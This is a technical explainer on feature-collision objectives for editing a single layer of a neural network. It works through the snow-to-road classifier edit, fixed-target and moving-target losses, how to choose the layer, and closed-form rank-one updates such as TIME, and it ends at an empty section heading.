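# Feature-collision objectives for editing one layer of a neural network

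## What it means for two inputs to collide inside a network

A feature-collision objective is a formula for correcting a trained neural network. It measures the distance between the network's internal responses to two different inputs, such as a photograph of a car on a road and the same photograph with snow in place of the road. An engineer then changes weights in the network until that distance is small, without labeling the object in either picture. Afterward, the network handles the snowy car much as it handles the car on the road.

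### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network of the simplest kind is a chain of functions. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes it as one function nested inside the next. Each function in the chain is a layer: a list of numbers goes in, another list comes out, and the next layer takes that list as its input. With L layers,

f(x) = f_L( … f₂( f₁(x) ) … ).

For an image classifier, x is the list of pixel values and f(x) is a list of scores, one per class. A typical layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W and then applies a fixed non-linear function σ to each number in the result, so its output is σ(Wz). σ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero.

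Training sets a network's weights, which are the same numbers for every input picture. Activations are the numbers a layer outputs for one particular picture. Researchers also call them features, and the two words mean the same thing here. An edit changes weights in order to change the activations that certain inputs produce.

In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) study how edits affect a network's robustness. They write f≤l for the first l layers combined and f>l for the remaining layers. The vector of activations at layer l for an input x is f≤l(x), and the network's output is f(x) = f>l(f≤l(x)).

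The edited layer, l, is the layer whose weights the edit changes. Its input vector is called the key, and its output vector is called the value. These names come from treating the layer as an associative memory, which returns a stored value for each key. In an image network, a layer usually has one key and one value for each position on a grid over the image, but a single position is enough for the definitions.

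### A classifier that fails on snow

The standard example comes from *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Such a classifier can identify vehicles on roads accurately but do noticeably worse when the vehicles are on snow.

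The usual repair is to fine-tune the network on correctly labelled photographs of vehicles in snow. Santurkar and colleagues argue that these photographs may be hard to collect, and that nobody knows in advance how well a correction learned from labelled cars will generalize to trucks or scooters.

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as optimising a network's parameters on labelled data, and model editing as changing its behaviour on target inputs while preserving it elsewhere. The two overlap, since *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a well-chosen part of a network as an editing method, and reports that it outperforms specialised ones. Weight edits are more clearly distinct from steering, in which an engineer adds a vector to the activations each time the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025)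 calls steering temporary and weight edits permanent.

For the snow problem, Santurkar and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand, and replaced it with snow texture. The original photograph is the reference input, x, and the snowy version is the changed input, x'. The edit is meant to make the network treat x' the way it currently treats x. The key for x is k, and the key for x' is k'.

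Brown and colleagues store each example as a triple (x, x', y), where y is the class label. An engineer can use the pair (x', y) for fine-tuning, which trains the network to label a snowy picture "police van", for example. A collision edit uses the pair (x, x') instead and trains the network to treat the second picture as it treats the first. It needs labels only for evaluation, because measuring the edited network's accuracy on new snowy vehicles requires labeled pictures.

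### Why a match at one layer is enough

Suppose an edit succeeds completely, so that f≤l(x) = f≤l(x'). The later layers compute their result from that vector and from nothing else. They receive the same vector in both cases, so they return the same result:

f(x) = f>l( f≤l(x) ) = f>l( f≤l(x') ) = f(x').

That is the entire argument. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, give the formal version: two different inputs collide at a layer when the network up to that layer gives both of them the same features. Equal outputs follow, they add, because a network's operations are deterministic once training is over. (Some networks switch off units at random during training, and the argument would fail for them at that stage.)

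In many networks, later layers depend on more than layer l's output, because residual connections carry a vector around the layer and add it back afterwards. If a layer computes g(k) and the network passes on k + g(k), then making g(k) equal to g(k') still leaves the two sums differing by k − k'. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, met the same difficulty when matching activations for a different purpose. In networks with residual connections, they matched only at stages where all the branches converge, which guaranteed that every later stage matched too.

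A collision at one layer carries forward to later layers, but Feather and colleagues point out that earlier layers generally still respond differently to the two inputs. In the snow example, the vectors entering the edited layer for snow and asphalt, k and k', are still different, and the edited layer has to map both to the same value. Matching outputs at the end of the network also don't imply a collision in the middle. Two photographs can both be classified as "police van" through quite different activations.

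If the collision is exact, the network gives x' the same 1,000 scores as x, so the top class, the network's confidence in it and the runners-up all match. Mistakes carry over too, so if the network classifies the van on the road as an ambulance, it will also classify the van on snow as an ambulance.

### Turning equality into an objective

Exact equality is a severe demand on two vectors that may have thousands of entries, so the edit minimises a distance. Brown and colleagues use the mean squared error,

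(1/n) ‖ f≤l(x) − f≤l(x') ‖²,

where n is the number of activations at layer l. In words: subtract one vector from the other, square each difference, and take the average. The loss is zero when the inputs collide exactly and small when they nearly do, though how much a small remaining distance can still matter to the final output depends on the later layers. A feature-collision objective is any loss of this kind, one that measures the distance between two inputs' activations at a chosen layer and that an engineer minimises by changing weights.

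The formula does not specify whether the activations of x may change during the edit. A toy layer with two inputs, one output and no σ illustrates the choice. If its weights are (1, 2), k = (3, 1) and k' = (1, 1), the layer outputs 3 + 2 = 5 for x and 1 + 2 = 3 for x'.

In the fixed-target form, the engineer records the 5 before the edit, holds it constant, and looks for weights that send k' to 5, such as (0, 5). Santurkar and colleagues use this form. At each position where the road was, they measure the distance between the value recorded from the original picture and the value the edited layer produces from the snowy picture's key. Their loss is the sum of these distances.

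In the moving-target form, the engineer recomputes both values with the new weights at every step. The weights (0, 5) also bring this loss to zero, but so do (0, 2), which send both keys to 2, a value that neither input had before. Direct low-rank editing, one of Brown and colleagues' methods, has this form. They explain in a footnote that its loss compares two outputs of the layer under the same updated weights, and that the two keys stay fixed because no earlier layer changes.

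An edit can meet the recorded target and still fail to protect the reference input. The weights (1, 4) send k' to 5, which satisfies the fixed-target loss perfectly, but they also send k to 7, so the network's response to the van on the road changes too. This is collateral change, meaning any change the edit causes on inputs it was not supposed to affect. It can occur even on pictures unrelated to the pair, since every input passes through the edited layer.

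One way to restrain an edit is to use a low-rank update, which adds to W a product of two thin matrices, UVᵀ. In the thinnest case, these are single columns u and v, and the update changes the layer's response to a key k, before σ, by (v·k)u. If k is at right angles to v, then v·k is zero and the response doesn't change. The update can therefore alter the response along only one direction of the layer's input, or a few directions if the matrices are a little wider. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, u and v together hold 8,192 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million weights in W.

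A label imposes a different kind of constraint. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that training examples directly specify what the output layer must do, but not what the other layers must do. If the engineer labels the snowy picture "police van", any weights that rank that class first will satisfy the label, including weights that raise the "police van" score on every picture. A collision objective instead constrains n numbers in the middle of the network and does not specify a class. Because the pair ties snow to road and the loss includes no class name, a pair made from a police van might also help with trucks.

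### Moving the input and moving the weights

Researchers were matching activations years before Brown and colleagues wrote about editing, but mostly by holding the weights fixed and changing the input. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) tested the robustness of face-recognition systems by altering photographs of faces until the network's features for them resembled those of a chosen target. They credit Sabour and colleagues with a similar earlier technique. Researchers studying data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, began using the term "feature collision" in 2018.

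In 2019, Li, Zhang and Malik broadened the term in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* to cover any inputs that share the same activations at some layer. They borrowed it from hashing, where two inputs collide if they have the same hash, and noted that data-poisoning researchers had used it in a related but narrower sense. Such collisions are common in networks with ReLU, because ReLU maps every negative number to zero. Li, Zhang and Malik found whole regions of colliding images. When they drew 2,000 images at random from one such region in VGG16, the network put all of them in the target's class.

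In the toy layer, the values for k and k' differ because the weights (1, 2) turn the difference k − k' = (2, 0) into 2. If the weights stay fixed and (1, 2) replaces k', the new value is 1 + 4 = 5, which matches the value for k. The difference from k is now (2, −1), which the weights turn into 2 − 2 = 0. Ozbulak and colleagues search for inputs this way, by adding vectors that a layer's existing weights send to zero, so they find distinctions that the network already discards. An edit instead keeps the original difference (2, 0) and removes a distinction that the network used to make, by changing the weights until they send that difference to zero, as (0, 5) does.

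Not every network has collisions for the first procedure to find. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, a 2026 paper on single layers with binary inputs and outputs, notes that collisions must exist whenever a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, because there are more possible input patterns than output patterns. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models with smooth activation functions, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word in the prompt). Ordinary training preserves this property, and they found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. The exceptions they describe all involve deliberately chosen weights. For example, if two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding (the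 vector that represents an item at the network's entrance), prompts that differ only by swapping those items collide.

Brown and colleagues turned deliberate collision into a general editing task, which they call "output collision", and they describe its training pairs as "feature collision style" data. In some passages, "output collision" means that the outputs of layer l should agree, and in others that the outputs of the whole network should; "feature-collision objective" refers only to the match at layer l. Their local version of the task changes only the weights of layer l, so the keys k and k' stay fixed. Their global version changes every layer up to and including l, so the keys shift along with the values during the edit.

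## Choosing the pair of inputs, the layer and the positions to match

Before changing any weights, an engineer has to choose which two pictures to pair, the layer at which to match their activations, and the positions to match on that layer's grid. The loss doesn't measure whether these choices are right, so if they are wrong, the optimiser can bring the loss to zero and still produce a useless edit.

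### Building the pair

Santurkar and colleagues built the police-van pair by hand, with a snow texture from Flickr. For another edit, they started with the changed input, x'. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can mistake a household object for an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it. One version of x' was a photograph of a teapot with such a label, and another was an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word pasted on. They made x by covering the word with a white patch.

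In both cases the two pictures differ only in what the network should ignore. This matters because the loss penalises every difference in activations, whatever caused it. Suppose the snowy picture showed a different van at dusk. The difference between the two keys would then be s + c, where s comes from the snow and c from the new van and the light. For a linear layer in the moving-target form, a collision requires only that the new weights W′ satisfy W′(s + c) = 0. Weights with W′s = −W′c meet that condition, but the layer can still respond strongly to snow in a picture taken at noon. If only the snow changes, c is zero and a collision forces W′s = 0.

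The framing has to stay the same too, because the loss compares activations position by position. If the van stood further to the left in one picture, the loss would compare asphalt with a tyre at some positions.

Editing pictures by hand is slow, so Santurkar and colleagues also automated it. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a type of object or surface, finds a concept such as road, grass or wheel in existing photographs. A style-transfer model then repaints those pixels with the texture of another image, such as snow or wood, while keeping the fine detail of the original. They used two segmentation models, one that recognises 182 concepts and one that recognises 1,230. They counted a pixel as part of a concept only if the first model gave it a probability of at least 0.80, or the second at least 0.15, and ignored concepts that covered fewer than 100 pixels. They collected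 three images for each style, made the training pairs from one, and held back the other two to test whether the edit worked beyond that one image.

One pair can be enough, as in the snow edit, but in tests on VGG16, using more pairs generally corrected more mistakes, including mistakes on classes that did not appear in the pairs.

All of this assumes that the engineer knows what is going wrong. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that the user must know the new concept, its location in the image and the concept to map it to, and that this information may not be available in practice. They make pairs with CutMix, which pastes a small patch of an unrelated image onto a photograph at a random location. They match the two pictures' output probabilities rather than their activations, and use the pairs to train a second network that selects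 which weights to edit. Because a random patch doesn't represent any particular concept, these pairs seem poorly suited to a targeted edit such as mapping snow to road.

### When the concept decides the label

Using a pair assumes that the difference between the pictures should not affect the label. This is true for vehicles on snow, but for a class such as "ski", snow is part of the evidence, and an edit that maps snow to road removes some of it. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the snow edit may be inappropriate if the dataset contains classes that nobody could recognise without snow. In their own case the harm was slight, as the edited network correctly classified three fewer of 246 ImageNet test images containing snow.

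The problem is worse when the concept is the object itself. If a style-transfer model repaints a dog, even a person may not be able to tell whether it is a terrier or a poodle, and teaching the network to treat the repainted dog as a terrier can't help with other breeds. Santurkar and colleagues checked the combinations of concept and class by hand and removed such cases, including "person" for items of clothing such as "suit".

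Brown and colleagues skipped this step when they built 136 datasets by combining 17 concepts with 8 styles. They argue that bad combinations are unlikely to dominate because each of their training sets draws on many classes, whereas Santurkar and colleagues took the pairs for each edit from a single class. That is a reasonable defence for an average over 136 datasets, but it doesn't help someone making a single edit with a bad combination.

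A pair can also be harmless but pointless if the network already ignores the difference between the two inputs. To avoid this, Santurkar and colleagues kept only concepts that affected at least three classes. A concept counted as affecting a class if it appeared in at least 20% of that class's test images and repainting it lowered accuracy on those images by at least 15%.

### Choosing positions on the grid

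A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position on its grid, and the grid gets coarser with depth. VGG16 takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, and its last convolution works on a 14 × 14 grid, so each position corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

An engineer can mark the road in a picture with a 224 × 224 mask of ones and zeros, then scale the mask down to 14 × 14 to find the matching positions in the layer. If the road fills the bottom 80 rows of pixels, the small mask covers the bottom five rows of the grid, or 70 of the 196 positions. The engineer also needs a rule for 16 × 16 blocks of pixels that are only partly road, such as keeping those that are at least half road.

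Santurkar and colleagues adapted their method from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which edited generators, networks that produce images, and used a mask to restrict the loss to the region the user wanted to change. Santurkar and colleagues tested the method without the mask, matching activations over the whole image, and the edits corrected more mistakes. They then left the mask out of both the snow edit and the iPod edit.

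Their hypothesis is that the extra positions act as a regulariser, meaning that they restrain the weights from changing more than necessary. The fixed-target form shows how this could work. Write g(k; W) for the value that the edited layer returns for key k with weights W. At a position where the snow has not altered the layer's input, k' equals k, and the term in the loss is

‖ g(k; W) − g(k; W′) ‖.

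This term is zero before the edit and grows if the new weights change the layer's response to the van, the sky or the trees. In the moving-target form, the same term compares g(k; W′) with itself, so it is zero for any weights. Matching the whole image therefore does not keep those responses from changing.

The improvement may have a second cause. An activation deep in a network depends on much more of the picture than its own block, such as a square 196 pixels wide at VGG16's last convolution. Snow under the van therefore also changes the activations at the van's positions, and a loss that covers only the road doesn't correct those changes. The ablation compares results with and without the mask, so it can't separate this explanation from the regularisation hypothesis.

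In any case, the mask limits only what the loss measures. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so an edit that the engineer fits to the road also acts on the rest of the picture. (In a language model, the corresponding choice is which tokens to match.)

### Early layers and late layers

Activations in early layers mostly describe small local details such as edges and colours, and may not distinguish snow from other white surfaces. Late layers are close to the class scores, and their activations may already mix the snow with the object's class, in which case a correction learned from a police van might not carry over to a fire truck. This reasoning favours a middle layer, but the experiments don't consistently support any one layer.

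Santurkar and colleagues found that edits to deeper layers of VGG16 corrected more mistakes, both for the class in the training pairs and for other classes. They used the last convolution for the snow edit. Mixing with the class did not appear to be a problem, but they only tried convolutions, and VGG16 has three more layers after those. When they fine-tuned a single layer with labels instead, going deeper generally helped the class in the training pairs but seemed to make results on other classes worse. Some of the risk of editing late layers may therefore come from training on a label, which a collision objective avoids.

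Yang and colleagues searched for the best layers to edit in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. They fine-tuned ten groups of three consecutive layers on 100 pictures of volleyballs that the network had classified as basketballs. Editing the feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 10 gave the best trade-off between correcting predictions on similar pictures and preserving predictions on unrelated ones. Editing attention changed the unrelated predictions more.

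Bau and colleagues tested whether positions on a layer's grid are independent enough to edit one at a time. They took a patch of activations from a generator, removed its neighbours, and ran it through the later layers to produce a piece of an image. They then compared these pieces with pieces of the same size cut from complete images, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is low when two collections of images look alike. A low score therefore meant that a patch depended little on its surroundings. By this test, the layers most suitable for editing were 6 to 11 in the StyleGANv2 generator and 4 onwards in Progressive GAN.

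Those numbers don't transfer to classifiers, because a generator works in the opposite direction, from an abstract code to pixels. The test also can't detect whether a layer has mixed a concept with a class. For one edit that reversed how a generated room reflects light from its windows, Bau and colleagues optimised each layer separately and kept the one with the lowest loss. That is risky for a classifier, because a layer can fit one pair perfectly and fail on every new picture.

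Residual networks have fewer candidate layers, because the residual connection around a block can weaken or cancel an edit made inside it. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last convolution in each block and treated the sum after the residual connection is added as the layer's output. Brown and colleagues also edited only those convolutions in their residual networks.

### Can an engineer predict the best layer?

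Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to retrain depend on what has changed in the data. They retrained one block of a network on a small labelled dataset and froze the rest. Retraining the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes of familiar classes, and the last layer for changes in how features relate to labels. In a controlled version of the experiment, they added noise to a single block and then retrained one block at a time. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining the last layer.

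Santurkar and colleagues got their best results for snow on a road by editing the last convolution, although snow looks like a change to the input and this pattern would therefore suggest an early layer. The reason may be that blur or noise affects the whole picture in much the same way, so one change to an early layer can undo it everywhere, while snow replaces only one surface. A low-rank update can remove snow only if the layer represents it along a few directions, which is more likely deeper in the network. This is a conjecture, and the two experiments also used different losses.

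One way to choose the layer is to find where the network stores a piece of information and make the edit there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using causal tracing. In this method, a researcher adds noise to the words that name the subject of a fact, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

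Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the model GPT-J and compared the results with the success of ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one update to one layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

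ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so that one bad layer probably accounts for much of the variance. The 94.7% figure therefore doesn't mean that the layer had to be chosen carefully.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) assumes that different layers store different knowledge. For each new fact, its method selects the layer with the strongest feed-forward activations, then edits that layer and its two neighbours.

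Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer for every edit on three language models and five datasets. They found that one fixed layer usually comes close to the best layer for each individual edit. With LLaMA2-7B on the ZSRE dataset, the fixed layer scored 96.7%, compared with 96.9% for individually chosen layers. The gap was wider with Gemma3-12B on the WikiBio dataset, where the fixed layer scored 85.4% and individually chosen layers scored 93.0%.

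The best fixed layers varied between models but much less between datasets. A layer chosen on 10% of a dataset also worked well on the other 90%. Datta and colleagues also propose computing the gradients of the loss for the old answer and for the new answer at each layer, then choosing the layer where the inner product of the two, summed over a sample of edits, is largest. This was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, and usually led to better edits than causal tracing did.

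These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because Datta and colleagues' main tests only replaced facts, whereas Lee and colleagues compared different kinds of change. A layer that worked for snow is a sensible first guess for gravel on the same network, but a weaker guess for a different kind of edit. There is less evidence for image models, and *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) describes the question of where to edit as underexplored.

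### Choosing by trial

The most dependable way to choose the layer is to try the edit at several layers and compare the results. Santurkar and colleagues set aside 30% of the repainted pictures to do this. They chose the combination of layer, learning rate and number of steps that corrected the most mistakes, rejecting any that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%. If no combination passed, they made no edit. They had too few real photographs of snowy vehicles to set any aside, so for that edit they used settings that had worked well on the repainted pictures.

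Lee and colleagues also found that retraining each block in turn and choosing the best one on held-out data gave higher accuracy than their best automatic rule on six of seven tasks. This requires one training run per block. Both procedures need labelled images.

Brown and colleagues found that edits at different layers can be similarly accurate on the edited concept but differ in how well the network performs under distribution shifts, such as blurred pictures. Accuracy on the edited concept is therefore not enough to choose between layers. The best layer also varied with the task. When they fine-tuned single layers of CLIP with labels, tuning earlier layers worked better than tuning later ones for reading house numbers. For estimating distances in driving scenes, tuning a single late layer could beat tuning the whole network at the same ImageNet accuracy.

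A workable order for these decisions is:

1. Find a difference that causes mistakes and should not affect the label.
2. Check for classes where it does affect the label, and narrow or abandon the edit if those classes matter.
3. Take a reference input that the network classifies correctly and change only the concept, keeping the framing fixed.
4. Match the whole image first, and try a mask as an alternative.
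5. List a few candidate layers, including late convolutions. In a residual network, use only the last convolution of each block.
6. Edit each candidate separately and compare them on held-out pictures of the concept, ordinary pictures and corrupted ones.
7. Start from the winning layer for similar edits to the same network, and search again for a different kind of edit.

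## Solving for the new weights with earlier layers fixed

After choosing the pair, the layer and the positions, an engineer must find weights that make the loss small. Freezing every layer before the edited one makes this much easier. If the edited layer has no non-linearity, a formula gives the weights directly.

### Frozen layers turn the keys into constants

With layers 1 to l − 1 frozen, the keys k = f≤l−1(x) and k' = f≤l−1(x') are constants. The engineer can run both pictures through the early layers once, store the two vectors and put the pictures aside. The moving-target loss then becomes

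(1/n) ‖ σ(W′k) − σ(W′k') ‖²,

and the only unknown in it is the new weight matrix W′. In the fixed-target form, the recorded value v = σ(Wk) replaces σ(W′k).

Keeping the earlier layers fixed greatly reduces the computation. In VGG16, each optimisation step runs through only the last convolution, which holds about 2.4 million weights, instead of all 13, which together hold about 14.7 million. Santurkar and colleagues needed a little over a minute per edit, even though their settings called for 10,000 to 80,000 steps. Bau and colleagues needed about eight seconds to change a rule in StyleGANv2.

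Bau and colleagues edited a single layer mainly to avoid overfitting, rather than for speed. When they adjusted all of a generator's weights to make its finished images match the ones the user wanted, the network had so many adjustable weights that it quickly overfit, reproducing the examples without learning a general rule. The approach began to work when they changed only one layer's weights and measured the loss on that layer's output instead of on the finished image.

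Brown and colleagues describe a global version in which layers 1 to l change together. Stored keys are then out of date after one step, so both images have to go through all l layers at every step.

The problem also stops being convex, even if every layer is linear. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint between two settings than at both of them. Suppose two layers multiply their input by the numbers w₁ and then w₂, and an input of 1 should produce an output of 1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this, but their midpoint, (0, 0), outputs 0.

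### The smallest change in each form

With a single linear layer and fixed keys, the problem is convex. Leaving out the constant 1/n, the fixed-target loss is ‖W′k' − Wk‖² and the moving-target loss is ‖W′k' − W′k‖². Both are squares of expressions linear in W′, so minimizing either one is an ordinary least-squares problem.

Infinitely many W′ fit one pair exactly, because the pair constrains W′ in only one direction. The natural choice is the one with the smallest change Δ = W′ − W from the original weights W. The size of Δ is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

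In both forms, the engineer is looking for the smallest matrix Δ that sends a known vector a to a known vector b:

- In the fixed-target form, a = k' and b = Wk − Wk'.
- In the moving-target form, a = k' − k and b = −W(k' − k).

Each row of Δ must have a prescribed inner product with a, and the shortest row that achieves this points along a. The answer is therefore

Δ = b aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This update is a column times a row, so it has rank one. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn et al., 2025) proves with Lagrange multipliers that it is the unique smallest solution. Gradient descent from W with small enough steps converges to the same solution, because the gradient of either loss is always a column times aᵀ.

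The two forms behave differently in a small example. Let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), with k = (1, 1) and k' = (1, 2). The layer outputs (3, 1) for x and (4, 2) for x'.

In the moving-target form, k' − k = (0, 1), which W maps to (1, 1). The smallest change that makes W map this difference to zero is to subtract the outer product of (1, 1) and (0, 1), which sets the second column of W to zero.

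In the fixed-target form, the output for k' must move from (4, 2) to (3, 1). The smallest change to the weights that does this is (−1, −1)(1, 2)/5, which subtracts 0.2 from each entry in the first column and 0.4 from each entry in the second.

| Weights | Rows of the matrix | Output for k | Output for k' | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1), (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |
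| Smallest moving-target change | (2, 0), (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Smallest fixed-target change | (1.8, 0.6), (−0.2, 0.6) | (2.4, 0.4) | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) |

The moving-target edit makes the two inputs collide exactly, but at (2, 0), a value that neither had before. The later layers now produce the same output for x and x', but that output may be wrong for both. The fixed-target edit gives x' the value that x used to have, but it also moves x to (2.4, 0.4), so the two inputs still don't collide even though the loss is zero.

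After the smallest fixed-target change, drift leaves a fraction (k·k')/‖k'‖² of the original difference. Here that fraction is 3/5. If the keys are at right angles, the fraction is zero and x's output doesn't change. If they are almost equal, the fraction is close to 1, and the edit shifts both outputs by nearly the same amount.

This is awkward, because a carefully built pair differs only in the snow and may well have similar keys. The formula needs a further constraint, such as the weighting by other keys' statistics that Bau and colleagues use.

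The moving-target form doesn't have this problem, but it requires a bigger change when the keys are similar. The size of the change is ‖W(k' − k)‖/‖k' − k‖, compared with ‖W(k' − k)‖/‖k'‖ for the fixed-target form. In the example, the sizes are 1.41 and 0.63.

Many layers also add a constant vector, the bias, to their output. A bias of (−1, −1) would send k' to (3, 1) and satisfy the fixed-target loss with no change to W. But it would also send k to (2, 0), so the difference between the two outputs would not change. For a linear layer, the bias cancels out of the moving-target loss. A collision edit should therefore change only the weights that multiply the key, as Santurkar and colleagues do.

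### A closed-form edit for text-to-image models

Text-to-image models fill in details that the user leaves out. For example, Stable Diffusion draws red roses when the prompt is "a pack of roses". *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) presents TIME, a method for changing such defaults. TIME is a fixed-target collision edit with an exact solution.

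The user supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", as the changed input and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses", as the reference input. After the edit, the model should treat the source prompt as it treated the destination prompt before the edit.

TIME edits the cross-attention layers, where information from the text enters the image being generated. The token vectors come from a text encoder, which TIME leaves frozen. Each cross-attention layer multiplies every token's vector by two matrices. Attention researchers call the two results "keys" and "values", but here the token's vector is the key and both results are values. Both results are linear in the token's vector, so least squares applies directly.

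For each token in the source prompt, Orgad and colleagues find the same token in the destination prompt and record its value, vᵢ = Wkᵢ. "Roses" pairs with "roses". "Blue" has no partner, so they drop it, but the encoder has already mixed its meaning into the vector for "roses". The loss for each matrix is

Σᵢ ‖ W′k'ᵢ − vᵢ ‖² + λ ‖ W′ − W ‖².

The second term uses the Frobenius norm and penalises movement away from the original weights, and λ sets its strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives

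W′ = (λW + Σᵢ vᵢk'ᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ k'ᵢk'ᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Any positive λ guarantees that the inverse exists. With only one token, the formula reduces to

W′ = W + (v − Wk')k'ᵀ / (λ + ‖k'‖²),

which is the smallest fixed-target change with λ added to the denominator. In the two-by-two example, ‖k'‖² is 5, so setting λ = 5 halves the change. The output for k' then moves only halfway to its target, to (3.5, 1.5), and k drifts half as far, to (2.7, 0.7).

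Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 16 cross-attention layers. The matrices that TIME edits make up 2.2% of the model's parameters, and an edit took about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Across 104 test edits, the share of images that matched the destination prompt rose from 10.5% to 88.1% for the source prompts, and from 12.3% to 69.0% for related prompts, such as "a puppy" after an edit that made dogs green. The edits also affected nearby prompts whose images should not have changed, such as "a cat". The share of these images that kept their original look fell from 90.1% to 68.3%.

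On a small validation set, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 improved preservation of nearby prompts from 65.4% to 74.5%, but cut success on related prompts from 67.8% to 33.1%. Varying λ between 0.1 and 10 made little difference, presumably because λ matters only once it is comparable to the squared lengths of the keys. Below 0.01, the closed-form solution became numerically unstable, because a few tokens can't span the input space and the matrix to invert is then nearly singular when λ is tiny.

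Orgad and colleagues also tried keeping the cross-attention matrices fixed and training the earlier layers, in the text encoder, to produce token vectors that hit the same targets. This took 10 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of success on related prompts and preservation of nearby ones. The best encoder run reached 52.1%, compared with 66.6% for TIME. The trained encoder also often led to incoherent images.

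The comparison slightly favours TIME, because only TIME's loss penalised distance from the original weights. The encoder runs used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero instead.

A later method, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), also solves for the cross-attention weights in closed form and makes an edit in under a minute.

### Context as a rank-one weight change

The fixed-target formula also describes a computation in unedited language models. In a transformer, the feed-forward part of each layer first multiplies the attention part's output by a matrix W.

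Let k be the attention part's output for a token when the prompt includes some context, such as a few worked examples. Let k' be the output for the same token without that context. Dherin and colleagues show that the change

Δ = W(k − k')k'ᵀ / ‖k'‖²

makes (W + Δ)k' equal to Wk. A block with the edited matrix and no context therefore gives the same output as the original block with the context. The model never computes Δ when it runs. The result is a mathematical equivalence, which they present as a possible explanation of how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

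Their proofs show that every rank-one solution has the form b wᵀ/(w·k'), where b = W(k − k') and w is any vector not orthogonal to k'. Choosing w = k' gives the smallest change, but an engineer editing the layer can choose a different w that makes a larger change and affects other keys less.

The equivalence holds for one token at a time. A different token has a different k' and needs a different Δ, but an editor wants one change that works for every token. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues fitted a single Δ by least squares to between 1 and 100 tokens and tested it on 100 new ones. With few tokens, the change overfitted. As they added more, the error on new tokens approached the error on the fitted ones.

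*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to other token positions and later blocks, and the change to W is still rank one.

### Layers with a non-linearity

Most layers that engineers want to edit include a non-linearity, and often a normalisation step as well. Bau and colleagues note that this rules out the exact solution, so they use gradient descent. Santurkar and colleagues also use gradient descent, treating a convolution, its batch normalisation and its ReLU as one layer. They measure the loss after the ReLU and adjust only the convolution's weights, so the gradients pass through only this one layer. For the snow edit, they took 20,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

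ReLU makes the loss non-convex and can block learning. Suppose one unit should output 3 for x', but the weighted sum entering its ReLU is −1. The unit outputs 0, and would still output 0 if the weights changed slightly, so the gradient is zero and the output never moves towards 3. In a convolution, other positions on the grid may still supply a gradient.

Matching the vectors before the ReLU avoids this problem. Equal inputs to σ give equal outputs, so a match at Wk guarantees a match at σ(Wk), and the closed-form solution applies again. Dherin and colleagues do this because finding every weight change that preserves the block's final output would be intractable.

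Matching before the ReLU is stricter than necessary, though. If the reference input gives (3, −1) before the ReLU, it gives (3, 0) afterwards. An edit that only has to match after the ReLU can send k' to, for example, (3, −1), (3, −5) or (3, 0) before it, while an edit that matches before the ReLU must send k' to exactly (3, −1). This extra requirement can leave less freedom to preserve the layer's outputs on other inputs.

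### Solutions that bring the loss to zero and ruin the layer

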